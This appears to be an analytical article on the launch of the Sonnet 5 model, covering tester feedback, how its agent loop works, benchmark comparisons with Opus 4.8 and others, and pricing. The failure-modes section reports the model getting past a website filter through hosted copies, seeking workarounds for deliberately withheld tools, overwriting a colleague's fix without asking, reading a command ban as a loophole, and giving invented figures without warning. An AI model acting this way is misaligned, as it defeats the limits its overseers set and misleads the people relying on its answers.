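The inference is weaker as an account of Anthropic's motives. The launch came eighteen days after the order, which was almost certainly too soon for Anthropic to have trained a model, tested it for safety and collected reports from customers. The launch was also roughly on schedule, since Sonnet 4.6 came out 141 days after Sonnet 4.5, and Sonnet 5 came out 133 days after Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic would probably have released a Sonnet that summer whatever the Commerce Department did.

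Anthropic could still sell Opus 4.8 while the order was in effect, a good model and a better substitute for Fable 5 than Sonnet 5 could be.

Mid-tier models could be restricted too. OpenAI's limited preview covered its midrange model, GPT-5.6 Terra, as well as its flagship. If Anthropic was right that Sonnet 4.6 could write the same exploit code as Fable 5, a government that applied its standard consistently could also have restricted Sonnet models. Sonnet 5's availability depended on officials judging its overall ability rather than a single demonstration.

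The delay to Terra gave Anthropic a short advantage, because for nine days most customers could buy Sonnet 5 but not its closest OpenAI rival. The restrictions probably made the launch more valuable for at least a few weeks, but they are a poor explanation of why Anthropic built the model or sold it as an agent.

### What the early testers' praise is worth

The customers whose reports Anthropic published had used Sonnet 5 on real work, which few others had done by 30 June. But Anthropic had chosen both who tested the model and which of their comments to publish.

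Anthropic's *Behind the model launch*, an article about Opus 4.6, acknowledges that "not all of the feedback was glowing" and says that testers' comments help decide which version of a model the company ships. Critical comments are useful to Anthropic, but customers reading a launch announcement mostly see the favourable ones. Many testers also have a stake in the model's reputation. Those quoted for Sonnet 4.5 included the makers of Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding tools that offer Claude to their own customers, so praise for the model was also praise for their products.

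Such comments can look more independent once the press repeats them. ITPro wrote that "industry experts" considered Sonnet 4.6 significantly better than its predecessor, then quoted the president of Replit, which makes coding software, on the model's "extraordinary" ratio of performance to cost. The same quote appears in Anthropic's announcement.

Praise like this accompanied all three Sonnet launches, and Anthropic could probably have found some for a model that was only slightly better, so it is weak evidence of how large the improvement was. The reports on Sonnet 5 are more useful for the specific behaviour they describe, because other people can check whether the model finishes long tasks and checks its work unprompted.

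Every's reviewers published their findings two days after the launch. They judged the "most agentic Sonnet" claim mostly true but found the gains modest. Sonnet 5 made more decisions for itself than older Sonnets, though not always better ones. Kieran Klaassen watched it spend three hours on a broken software build, looping without progress. Austin Tedesco asked both it and Opus 4.8 to write a follow-up email to customers. Opus asked questions first and wrote something close to ready, while Sonnet 5 asked none and produced a draft that Tedesco would have had to rewrite line by line.

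The two groups partly answered different questions. Anthropic's testers compared Sonnet 5 with earlier Sonnets, while Every's staff mostly asked whether it could replace Opus 4.8, Fable 5 or GPT-5.5 in work they already did with those models. Every's tests were also informal, and one reviewer compared prices using the $3 rate that Anthropic later cancelled.

Both accounts of the model's persistence could be true. A model that keeps going where its predecessor gave up will finish more of the tasks it can solve and waste more time on those it can't. The reports are harder to reconcile on whether Sonnet 5 checks its own work. Cheng found that it only sometimes verified facts and fetched links from Every's archive without being asked, while GPT-5.5 did both reliably.

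## How the model works through a task

The early testers' finished tasks and Klaassen's three-hour loop came from the same basic procedure, in which the model chooses each step and when to stop.

### One pass around the loop

Anthropic's developer guide *How the agent loop works* describes the procedure. The harness first sends the model the user's goal, standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with text, tool calls or both. The harness runs the calls, adds the results to the context and sends everything to the model again. Each such cycle is a turn. The run ends when the model replies without a tool call, and the harness delivers that reply to the user as the result.

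The model plans by writing text, usually near the start of a task, rather than through a separate component. The plan affects later turns because it stays in the context, as a file or an error message does. The model can later abandon the plan. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of a plan to investigate three possible causes of a bug. If the first check finds the cause, Claude will typically say so and skip the other two.

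The harness controls what the model can do. It can run a tool call immediately, ask a person first, or refuse. After a refusal, the model gets a message saying so, and usually tries another approach or reports that it couldn't proceed. Developers can cap the number of turns or the amount spent, though Anthropic's software sets neither cap by default.

The harness doesn't evaluate the work unless a developer adds a check. It labels a run a "success" when the model stops by itself, even if the bug is still there. A model that stops halfway through a job and writes a positive summary gets the same label as one that completes it.

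### Fixing a failing test, with one mistake

The standard example of a task in Anthropic's guides is fixing a failing software test, which is a short program that runs another program and compares the result with the correct answer. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides such a task into gathering context, taking action and verifying the results, although these phases overlap.

In the invented example below, the model also makes a mistake. The shop that refunded the kettle uses a program to check whether a customer is still within the thirty-day limit. One of its 42 tests has started failing, and a programmer asks Sonnet 5 to fix the program.

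| Turn | What the model requests | What the harness returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run all the tests | 41 pass. One fails because the program refuses a claim made exactly 30 days after delivery |
| 2 | Open the file containing the refund rule | The rule accepts claims up to and including day 30 |
| 3 | Raise the limit to 31 and rerun the failing test | The test passes |
| 4 | Run all the tests again | 41 pass. A different one fails because the shop's website now promises customers 31 days |
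| 5 | Restore the limit to 30 and open the code that counts the days | The code counts the day of delivery as day one |
| 6 | Count the day of delivery as zero and run all the tests | All 42 pass |
| 7 | Search for other programs that use the same count | There are none |
| 8 | Nothing. The model explains the cause and the repair | The run ends |

The file from turn 2 showed that the rule was correct, so the fault had to be in the count of days. In turn 3, the model mistakenly changed the number that would make the test pass instead. If it had stopped there, it could have truthfully reported that the test now passed, but the shop would have been offering every customer an extra day.

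The recovery depended on turn 4, when the model ran all the tests, which the programmer hadn't requested. This produced an error about the website that didn't fit the model's explanation of the bug. A cap of three turns would have ended the run with the wrong repair in place.

### Effort and thinking

A developer can influence how many of these extra checks the model makes by changing the effort level. According to Anthropic, effort affects how long the model thinks, how many files it reads, how much it verifies, and how far it continues before returning to the user. The harness sends the chosen level with each request, and Anthropic trained the model to behave accordingly. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as a signal, not a strict token limit, so the model still thinks about a hard problem at low effort, but less than it would at a higher level.

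Sonnet 5 has five levels. This is how the company describes them in that document and in Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5*:

| Effort level | Suggested use |
|---|---|
| Low | Short, well-defined tasks, chat, and work where speed matters most |
| Medium | Saving tokens; roughly as capable as Sonnet 4.6 at high |
| High | The default for developers; roughly as capable as Sonnet 4.6 at max |
| Extra high | The hardest coding and agent tasks |
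| Max | The highest capability, regardless of how many tokens it takes |

Barlow tried Sonnet 5 at medium effort in the consumer app, so his Bath trip and household budget tasks ran one level below the default for developers. At low and medium effort, the model stays close to what the user asked for, and Anthropic warns that it may think too little about moderately complex tasks. In the refund example, it would probably drop turns 4 and 7 first.

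More effort doesn't fix every failure. Anthropic recommends raising it if the model skipped a file or didn't run the tests, but switching to a larger model if it had all the relevant information, clearly tried, and still got the answer wrong. By that rule, Klaassen's broken build called for a larger model, since three hours is already a lot of effort.

Sonnet 5 also uses adaptive thinking, in which it decides whether to reason before a reply and for how long. Adaptive thinking is on by default, whereas Sonnet 4.6 did not think unless the developer turned thinking on. Some of the improvement developers noticed when they switched may therefore have come from the new default. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 was less likely to use tools with thinking off.

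The model's thinking and its reply count toward the same output limit. If a developer sets that limit too low for a long task, the model can use nearly all of it on thinking and stop partway through the reply.

### Keeping track of a long run

Sonnet 5's context can hold one million tokens and doesn't reset between turns. If turns add 5,000 tokens on average, which a long file or test log easily could, the model runs out of room after 200 turns.

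The quality of the work can suffer well before that, because models stay focused less reliably as the context grows. This is one reason for compaction, in which a summary replaces the older part of the context. Anthropic's *Compaction*, a guide from shortly before the launch, describes the process. When the system detects that the context has passed a threshold (150,000 tokens by default, though developers can change it), the model writes a summary of the state of the task, the next steps and anything useful it has learned, then continues from there.

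When Anthropic tested Sonnet 5 on BrowseComp, a web search benchmark, it set compaction to summarize the model's context at 200,000 tokens, a fifth of the context window. A run that used all ten million tokens allowed would have needed dozens of summaries.

Each summary can lose something. If the programmer began by telling the model not to change the website's wording, a summary many turns later might leave this out, and the model would have no sign that anything was missing. Anthropic therefore advises users of Claude Code to put lasting rules in a separate file, which the harness includes every time. A model can also hand part of a job to a subagent, a separate run that usually starts with a fresh context and returns only its final answer.

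The model can also save space in its context by calling tools from code it writes. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking whether 20 employees have kept to their budgets. With ordinary tool calls, the model makes 20 requests, and thousands of expense items enter its context. With this method, it writes one short program that looks up all 20 employees and returns only those who overspent.

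The benefit depends on the task. On BrowseComp and a similar search test, Anthropic found that the method improved performance by an average of 11% and used 24% fewer input tokens. On a customer service test, where the model usually made one or two calls at a time, it didn't change scores and raised the cost by about 8%. It would be little help with the refund bug either, because the model had to read each result before it could choose the next step. The method can also reduce accuracy, because the model sees only what its program returns and can't notice anything odd in the data the program threw away.

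### Why length makes a task harder

If each of *n* independent steps succeeds with probability *p*, all of them succeed with probability *pⁿ*. The earlier estimates for four-step and twenty-step tasks use this formula. At 99% per step, a model would complete a 50-step task about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰) and a 200-step task about 13%.

The same formula gives the length of task that a model completes half the time, which is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 690 at 99.9%, so cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

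But the formula assumes that one wrong step ruins the task and that an error doesn't affect the chances of later steps succeeding. Neither assumption was true of the refund bug. Turn 3 was wrong, turn 4 exposed the error, and the run still ended with a correct repair.

Suppose the model still makes an error in 1% of steps but finds and repairs 80% of those errors. Only 0.2% of steps then leave an error uncorrected, and the chance of completing 50 steps rises from 61% to about 90% (0.998⁵⁰). If it repairs half of its errors, the chance is 78%. A model that never checked its work would have to get 99.8% of steps right the first time to reach 90%.

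Anthropic tells developers that Sonnet 5 uses tools and runs checks more readily than Sonnet 4.6, which supports the testers' reports of unprompted checking. Anthropic also wrote the launch announcement, but this advice is meant to help customers adjust their software, and they would soon notice if it were wrong. Cheng found that the model checked facts only some of the time, which is compatible with the advice because a model can check more often than its predecessor and still not do so reliably. The effort level may also have differed.

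The 80% figure is an illustration, and real checks vary in quality. The shop's programmers had written the tests independently of the model, so the tests could expose its mistakes. When a model reviews its own email, it may repeat the misunderstanding behind the draft. Self-checking is therefore probably more useful in programming than in work like the customer email that Tedesco would have had to rewrite.

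Repeated attempts at a repair aren't independent. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of working, ten in a row would fail less than 3% of the time. A model that is still retrying after three hours is probably trying variations on one wrong idea, with its earlier failures still in the context.

Some steps can't be undone, so checking them afterwards is too late. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, but Anthropic notes that this doesn't cover actions on outside systems, such as a database. During training, Sonnet 5 once overwrote a colleague's finished fix in a shared code store without asking, reasoning that the changes weren't "real".

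### How runs fail

Anthropic looked for typical failures mainly by collecting comments from people who tried early versions of Sonnet 5, inside and outside the company, and by using other Claude models to summarise tens of thousands of records from the model's training. The examples below show what can go wrong, but Anthropic gave few figures for how often. Some examples may come from versions that behaved worse than the finished model.

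**Stopping too early or too late.** At low effort, Sonnet 5 may still stop before finishing a task, as earlier Sonnets did. The harness can't detect this because any reply without a tool call ends the run. In training, Sonnet 5 also often had the opposite problem, going over the same points repeatedly. In one puzzle, it kept recounting the lines in a diagram and couldn't settle on a number. Klaassen's loop looks like the same problem on a larger scale.

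Claude Sonnet 5 invented missing information more often as training went on, especially when a task was impossible without it. One user asked for the total price of three water heaters and told the model to reply with only the figure. It couldn't look up the prices. In its reasoning, it described one estimate as "pure speculation", but it then answered $8,400 without any warning. In a chat, the mistake is limited to one bad answer, but an agent might go on to put the number in a budget or an order, and later steps would rely on it as fact. The finished model still invented less than Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's tests.

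**Working around deliberate limits.** Outside testers reported that Sonnet 5 too readily looked for workarounds when they had intentionally withheld a tool. Anthropic's monitoring found rare cases in which the model tried, sometimes successfully, to get past a filter that blocked certain websites during tests, for instance by using copies hosted elsewhere.

This failure is closely related to the persistence that testers liked. Whether a tool is broken or forbidden, the model may see only a message that its request failed. It has to work out which is the case, because trying another route is helpful if the tool is broken but wrong if it is forbidden. Checking its own work offers little protection, because the task gets done and the tests pass even when the model has bypassed a restriction.

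Sonnet 5 can follow instructions too literally. Early users at Anthropic found that it sometimes obeyed instructions that were probably accidental or irrelevant. It also doesn't apply an instruction about one item to the others, so Anthropic suggests stating the scope, such as by asking for a format in every section and not just the first. This literalness makes the model more predictable when a developer has written the instructions carefully.

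A literal reading can also create a loophole. In one training example, the standing instructions banned "arbitrary" use of a certain command, and Sonnet 5 ran it anyway because it read "arbitrary" as allowing some use.

Following instructions literally can make a better model look worse. If a developer asks for only the serious bugs in a program, Sonnet 5 may find the minor ones too but leave them out more faithfully than earlier models did. Its score on a test that counts reported bugs could then fall even if it found more of them. Anthropic recommends asking for every bug with a severity rating, then filtering the list in a separate step.

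## How close it came to the larger model

Anthropic's claim that Sonnet 5 performs close to Opus 4.8 rests mostly on benchmarks, so the rules of each test matter a lot. The June scores support the claim for web search and office documents, and roughly support it for most coding. They don't support it for hard reasoning without tools or for a demanding test of legal work.

The scores that Anthropic didn't measure itself came from Cursor, which makes a coding tool; Zapier, whose software links business apps; Harvey, which sells AI to law firms; and Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models. Artificial Analysis (2026) worked with Anthropic to test Sonnet 5 before its release, but used its own harness.

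### The scores in June 2026

The scores below are percentages, except on GDPval-AA v2, which uses a rating scale. The Opus 4.8 scores are Anthropic's published figures, several of them from its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as reproduced by R&D World (2026). On the tests that Anthropic ran, GPT-5.5's scores come from OpenAI or public leaderboards.

| Test | Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Who tested Sonnet 5 |
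|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (coding) | 63.2 | 58.1 | 69.2 | 58.6 | Anthropic |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (coding) | 80.4 | 67.0 | 82.7 | 83.4 | Anthropic |
| CursorBench (coding) | 61.2 | 49 | 63.8 | – | Cursor |
| OSWorld-Verified (computer use) | 81.2 | 78.5 | 83.4 | 78.7 | Anthropic |
| BrowseComp, one agent (web search) | 84.7 | 76.2 | 84.3 | 84.4 | Anthropic |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 43.2 | 34.6 | 49.8 | 41.4 | Anthropic |
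| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.4 | 46.8 | 57.9 | 52.2 | Anthropic |
| GDPval-AA v2 (office work) | 1618 | 1395 | 1615 | 1509 | Artificial Analysis |
| Toolathlon (work across many apps) | 54.3 | 49.4 | 59.9 | – | Anthropic |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 13.5 | 5.3 | – | 12.9 | Zapier |
| Legal Agent Benchmark, private tasks | 5.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 2.1 | Harvey |

One measure of how close Sonnet 5 came is the share of the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 that it closed. It closed all of the gap on BrowseComp and GDPval-AA v2, about 85% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 55% on OSWorld-Verified, 46% on SWE-bench Pro and 8% on the private legal tasks.

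The result on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score, falls in the middle of that range. Sonnet 5 scored 53, compared with 47 for Sonnet 4.6 and 56 for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases*. Sonnet 5 therefore closed two thirds of the gap between the other two models.

Nearly all of these results are for Sonnet 5 at max effort, whereas Barlow used the medium default. Many people who tried the model in its first weeks were therefore not using the setting that brought it close to Opus.

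### Coding

Each SWE-bench problem gives the model a real software project and a description of something to fix or add. The model changes the code and succeeds if the project's tests pass. The Pro version uses projects that programmers actively maintain, and its problems need larger changes across several files. Its solutions are also less likely to have leaked onto the public web, where a model could have learned them in training.

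Sonnet 5 finished six points behind Opus 4.8 on Pro. On SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of 500 problems that engineers had confirmed were solvable, Sonnet 5 scored 85.2% and Opus 88.6%. That 3.4-point gap is a little misleading, because models near the top of a scale have less room to differ. Sonnet 5 failed 30% more of the Verified problems than Opus did, but only 19% more of the Pro problems.

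Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks in which the model works by typing commands. Anthropic ran each one five times and averaged the results. The gap between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 is small: 2.3 points, or about two tasks.

The improvement over Sonnet 4.6 is less certain. Anthropic ran Sonnet 5 at extra high effort, a setting that Sonnet 4.6 doesn't have, and ran Sonnet 4.6 at high. Some of the 13-point gain may come from the higher effort setting. Artificial Analysis ran the same benchmark and measured a gain of nine points. GPT-5.5's score is hard to compare with either model's because it was measured with OpenAI's own harness, Codex CLI. Anthropic used mini-SWE-agent, which it chose after finding that a common alternative ran out of time 2.7 times as often at extra high effort.

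The best evidence on coding is probably CursorBench. Cursor draws the tasks from its staff's and customers' real use of its product, and runs them in the same harness that customers use. Cursor also offers models from several developers, so it has less reason than Anthropic to favour Claude. Sonnet 5 came within 2.6 points of Opus 4.8 and beat Sonnet 4.6 by 12 points.

Sonnet 5 made its largest coding gain on FrontierCode, a set of 150 tasks from Cognition, a company that makes coding agents. Maintainers of the software projects involved wrote the tasks. A change must pass tests that the model can't see, then earns points for qualities a maintainer would look for, such as including new tests and avoiding forbidden shortcuts. Sonnet 5 scored 38.8%, up from 15.1% for Sonnet 4.6, and GPT-5.5 scored 25.5%. This suggests that the new model's code was more acceptable to maintainers as well as more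 likely to run.

### Computer use and a change of set-up

OSWorld-Verified has 361 tasks in ordinary desktop programs, and Anthropic allowed up to 100 steps for each. The score is the share of tasks the model completes on its first attempt, averaged over five runs. Sonnet 5 scored 2.2 points below Opus 4.8, a difference of about eight tasks.

Comparing the launch announcements overstates Sonnet 5's improvement over Sonnet 4.6. The older model scored 72.5% in February, almost nine points below Sonnet 5's 81.2%. But Anthropic had since fixed a bug in the tool that lets the model zoom in on the screen, and had raised the limit on what the model could write per turn from 16,000 tokens to 128,000. When Anthropic retested Sonnet 4.6 under the new conditions, it scored 78.5%, so the changes to the set-up accounted for six points of the difference and the new model for 2.7.

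### The BrowseComp correction

BrowseComp tests whether an agent can locate hard-to-find information on the open web. Cheating is easy because people have published and discussed the questions online. Anthropic blocked a list of websites, along with any page that contained the word "browsecomp".

Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 scored almost the same when each worked alone. When several copies of a model could share the work, Sonnet 5 reached 86.6% and Opus 4.8 reached 88.5%.

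The original launch announcement included a chart that showed a weaker result for Sonnet 5, which Anthropic replaced the same day. The first chart used a simpler method, without the code-written tool calls that Anthropic normally allows on search tests or the usual token budget. News outlets had already written their articles. On 1 July, The Decoder updated *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap to Opus model series* (2026) to say that the new figures put Sonnet 5 roughly level with Opus 4.8 and further ahead of Sonnet 4.6 than the first chart had shown.

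The error made Anthropic's product look worse, so it is unlikely to have been an attempt to mislead, and the company added a dated note explaining the change. But both charts showed the same model, and its apparent distance from Opus depended on how much text it could work through and whether it could call tools from code. A customer with simpler software may get a result closer to the first. The scores for Sonnet 5 (84.7%), Opus 4.8 (84.3%) and GPT-5.5 (84.4%) are also a poor basis for ranking the models, since OpenAI used its own method to measure GPT-5.5.

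### Office work, and what an Elo gap means

Sonnet 5 scored slightly higher than Opus on GDPval-AA v2, a test of 220 tasks from 44 occupations. The models produce documents, slides, spreadsheets and other typical work products, and can use a terminal and the web. Because such work has no single right answer, Artificial Analysis compares two models' results for the same task without revealing which model made which. It then converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings, a system first used for chess players.

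On the usual Elo scale, a model rated *d* points above another should win 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their comparisons. Sonnet 5's three-point lead over Opus 4.8 gives an expected win rate of 50.4%, or about 111 wins in 220 comparisons, which amounts to a tie. The 223-point gap between Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 corresponds to a win rate of 78%, and the 109-point gap between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 to 65%. Fable 5, at 1783, would beat Sonnet 5 about 72% of the time.

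AA-Briefcase, a newer test from the same company, is closer to a real office project. Each project covers several weeks of linked tasks and includes thousands of source files. Sonnet 5 scored 1393 and Opus 4.8 scored 1352, which means Sonnet 5 would win about 56% of direct comparisons. Anthropic calls this a statistical tie too. Sonnet 5 took many more turns than Opus on both tests.

An Elo rating summarises results against several opponents, so it can be inaccurate for any one pairing. In Anthropic's own finance test, a Claude Opus 4.8 grader compared models' work on 294 tasks, such as building and auditing financial models, and Sonnet 5 scored 219 points higher than Sonnet 4.6. That gap implies a 78% win rate, but Sonnet 5 won 69% of the direct comparisons between the two. Anthropic had also held the ratings of four older models at earlier values, which may explain part of the difference.

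A tie in these tests is compatible with what happened to Austin Tedesco, the Every reviewer who got a nearly finished email from Opus 4.8 and an unusable one from Sonnet 5. If the two models are evenly matched, Opus should still win half the time, sometimes by a lot. But the ratings don't measure whether a draft is usable, which was his complaint. They only compare two pieces of work, so two drafts can tie even if both are bad.

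### Where Opus stayed ahead

Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge. Sonnet 5 scored 6.6 points below Opus 4.8 when the models answered without tools, and half a point below when both could search the web and run code.

The gap to Opus was also smaller with tools than without them on two chart-reading tests. It shrank from 5.7 points to 3.0 on ChartMuseum, whose questions about real charts require looking closely at the image, and from 3.5 to 1.6 on CharXiv Reasoning, which uses charts from scientific papers. Scores on the chart tests were approaching 90%, so the gap may have shrunk partly because there was little room left to improve, but that can't explain why it shrank on Humanity's Last Exam.

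The most likely explanation is that tools partly make up for a smaller model's weaker knowledge and reasoning. Sonnet 5 can look up a fact that Opus can supply without searching, or crop and enlarge a chart that Opus can read correctly at its original size. This supports the way Anthropic marketed the model, since "close to Opus" was most accurate when Sonnet 5 could act as an agent.

Sonnet 5 was plainly weaker than Opus 4.8 at mathematical proofs, where looking things up doesn't help much. On the six problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high school students, Sonnet 5 scored 79.5%, compared with 96.7% for Opus 4.8 and 55.0% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. Artificial Analysis found something similar on CritPt, a test of research-level physics. Sonnet 5 scored 17%, 14 points more than Sonnet 4.6 but less than Opus, GPT-5.5 at its higher settings and the Chinese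 model GLM-5.2.

### Nearly right, but not finished

People who hand over a job want all of it done, but several benchmarks give partial credit, which can make a model look closer to that than it is. On ProgramBench, for instance, a model has to rebuild a program from the finished product and its manual, without seeing the original code. Sonnet 5's rebuilt programs passed 76% to 86% of the hidden tests over five rounds of work, compared with 80% to 90% for Opus 4.8. That is impressive, but a database that fails a seventh of its tests would not be an acceptable replacement for a working one.

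Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark shows the difference best because it reports both numbers. Its 1,251 public tasks cover 24 areas of legal practice. In each task, the agent gets a folder of emails, templates and client files, with a short request like one a partner might send a junior lawyer. Experts wrote a checklist for each task, with a median of 56 items. A language model marks the work, which passes only if it meets every item.

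Anthropic ran 1,235 of the tasks, after excluding 16 with faulty data. Sonnet 5 met 88.3% of the criteria and fully passed 8.9% of the tasks. Sonnet 4.6 met slightly more of the criteria (88.5%) but fully passed about 11 fewer tasks (8.0%).

With 56 criteria, meeting 88% means missing six or seven. If the misses were scattered at random, only about 0.1% of tasks would pass (0.883⁵⁶). The actual pass rate was around 90 times higher, so the misses must cluster, with some tasks going almost perfectly and others going badly. Clustered errors are better for users than random ones, but only if users can tell which tasks went well. Otherwise a lawyer has to check every document in full, which reduces the time saved.

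The all-or-nothing rule is arguably too harsh. A draft that misses two minor points can still save someone hours, and many junior lawyers would probably fail a 56-item checklist too. The rule also magnifies marking errors. If the marker wrongly failed 1% of the criteria that a piece of work met, flawless work would pass all 56 only 57% of the time (0.99⁵⁶). The true share of finished jobs may therefore be well above 9%, though the rule affects every model and doesn't excuse a poor result relative to Opus.

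Sonnet 5 fully passed 5.8% of the private legal tasks that Harvey withholds so that models can't learn the answers, only slightly above its predecessor's 5.4%. The coding site CodingFleet, which copied the table from Anthropic's Fable 5 announcement, lists Opus 4.8 at 10.4%. The site doesn't say which tasks that figure covers, but its 2.1% for GPT-5.5 matches the score Anthropic reports for the private set, so the figures are probably comparable. If so, Opus 4.8 fully passed almost twice as many tasks as Sonnet 5.

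Zapier's AutomationBench is just as strict. It puts the agent in a simulated company with 47 apps and gives it one instruction, modelled on a workflow that real customers automate. The agent must find out how to reach the right apps, make dozens of calls that depend on one another, follow the company's written policies and ignore planted distractions. Software checks the records in every app, and a single wrong record fails the task.

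Sonnet 5 passed 13.5% of the private tasks, two and a half times Sonnet 4.6's 5.3%. This is one of its largest improvements, though Gemini 3.5 Flash, the cheaper Google model, passed 14.5%. The scores are low partly because the tasks are long. If a task took 30 calls and any mistake ruined it, a 13.5% pass rate would mean the model got about 93.5% of calls right. Sonnet 4.6 would have gotten about 90.7% right, only about three points lower.

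### Succeeding every time

Toolathlon, short for "Tool Decathlon", measures whether an agent can repeat a success, which matters to anyone who wants to leave it unsupervised. It has 108 tasks in areas such as office software, online shops and data analysis, and offers the model 604 tools in 32 applications. Anthropic ran each task three times. Sonnet 5 succeeded in 54.3% of all attempts, but it succeeded all three times on only 40.7% of the tasks.

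Anthropic's percentages convert to numbers of tasks:

| Model | All three attempts | Once or twice | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 24 | 43 |
| Sonnet 5 | 44 | 24 | 40 |
| Opus 4.8 | 52 | 21 | 35 |
| Mythos 5 | 63 | 9 | 36 |

The "never" column makes all the models look worse than they are, because about a quarter of the tasks are impossible as published and Anthropic left them in. Sonnet 5 completed 68 tasks at least once, which is most of the possible ones and only four fewer than Mythos 5. The larger model's advantage was mostly that it could repeat its successes more consistently.

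A quarter of Sonnet 5's successful attempts were on tasks that it also failed at least once, so a business that saw it complete a job had good reason to test it again before scheduling the job for every week. The share was a fifth for Opus 4.8 and about a twentieth for Mythos 5. By this measure, Sonnet 5 was fairly close to Opus 4.8, but both were much less dependable than Mythos 5.

### Tests by Mercor

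Mercor, a company that hires professionals to train and test AI models, tested Sonnet 5 on its own benchmark of software work, APEX-SWE. The tasks cover integration (connecting systems to one another) and observability (diagnosing faults in them). Sonnet 5 completed 43.7% of them and came third, behind Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, according to Mercor's *Claude Sonnet 5 earns #3 spot on APEX-SWE*.

Opus had scored 45.3%. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports margins of error of about six points either way, so this test does not show which model is better.

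The two models seem to have reached their totals differently. Sonnet 5 did better at integration, with 54.3% to Opus's 47.3%, and worse at diagnosis, with 33.0% to the 43.3% reported in Mercor's *Claude Opus 4.8 tops APEX-SWE, places 2nd on APEX-Agents*. Each half has fewer tasks and so a wider margin of error, which means chance could account for some of the difference. But the split fits the other evidence. Connecting two systems means trying things and seeing whether they work, which suits a persistent model with tools. Diagnosis depends more on reasoning about a cause that isn't visible, and Klaassen's three hours with a broken build were a failure of that kind.

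Mercor's other test, APEX-Agents, consists of long tasks from investment banking and management consulting. Sonnet 5 completed 8.8 percentage points more of them than Sonnet 4.6 and rose from 15th place to 10th. Opus 4.8 had taken second place a month earlier. New entries such as Fable 5 had pushed older models down since then, but probably not by eight places, so Sonnet 5 was likely some way behind Opus on this test. This contrasts with the ties on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, which also cover professional work. One possible reason is that Mercor's ranking counts completed tasks, whereas an Elo rating depends on which of two attempts is better, even if the better one is unfinished.

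### What the best models reach now

The best published results on the same tests are well above Sonnet 5's, and on AutomationBench the gap is enormous.

| Test | Sonnet 5 | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 63.2% | 80.3% | Mythos 5, June 2026 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 80.4% | 88.0% | Mythos 5, June 2026 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 81.2% | 85.4% | Mythos Preview, by June 2026 |
| BrowseComp | 84.7% | 93.3% (several agents) | Mythos 5, June 2026 |
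| Toolathlon | 54.3% | 61.7% | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 1618 | 1861 | Opus 5, July 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.4% | 74.2% | Fable 5.2, November 2026 |
| AutomationBench | 13.5% | 53.9% | Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 |

The November figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ahead of Anthropic's own model on AutomationBench. Fable 5.2 passed 51.4% of the workflows. If we again assume that a workflow takes 30 calls and every call must be right, the best score would mean the model got 98% of calls right. In five months, the best agents went from failing most of these workflows to completing about half.

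The June records are probably out of date, but developers have moved to harder editions of several tests, including OSWorld 2.1 and FrontierCode 2.0, and scores from different editions can't be compared. GDPval-AA ratings also change. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Opus 5 ahead of Fable 5 by 114 points, which implies that Fable 5's rating had fallen from 1783 in June to 1747. The 243-point gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in the table is therefore only approximate.

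By September, Sonnet 5 was far behind its successor. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 56 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that Artificial Analysis had placed Sonnet 5.5 two points below Opus 5.5 and 18 above Sonnet 5. That puts Sonnet 5 at 38, down from 53 at launch, but the model hadn't become worse. Artificial Analysis had rebuilt the index. The current version, described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, includes the company's own edition of AutomationBench, the kind of test on which Sonnet 5 had the most room to improve.

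## What a finished task costs

Most of the scores that put Sonnet 5 near Opus 4.8 were measured at max effort, the setting at which it uses the most tokens. Anthropic charges by the token, so this is also where Sonnet 5 saves the least money compared with Opus, and it may save none.

### The price list

Anthropic charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Sonnet 5, with the model's thinking counted as output. Opus 4.8 costs $5 and $25. The Next Web's claim that Sonnet 5 "costs less than half as much" is therefore true per token, but a task is cheaper on Sonnet 5 only if it takes less than 2.5 times as many tokens as on Opus, assuming a similar mix of input and output.

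Anthropic had planned to raise Sonnet 5's price to $3 and $15 on 1 September, which would have lowered the threshold: Sonnet 5 would have been cheaper only if it used less than 1.67 times as many tokens (5 ÷ 3). Anthropic cancelled the rise on 10 August in a note under the launch announcement, without giving a reason. In several tests, Sonnet 5's token use fell between the current threshold and the planned one, so the rise would have made it the more expensive model in those tests.

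### The new tokenizer

Customers moving from Sonnet 4.6 also have to allow for the new tokenizer, which Anthropic says produces up to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same text. At that maximum, text that counted as one million tokens on Sonnet 4.6 counts as 1.35 million on Sonnet 5 and costs $2.70 as input, compared with $3 on Sonnet 4.6. It would have cost $4.05 at the cancelled price.

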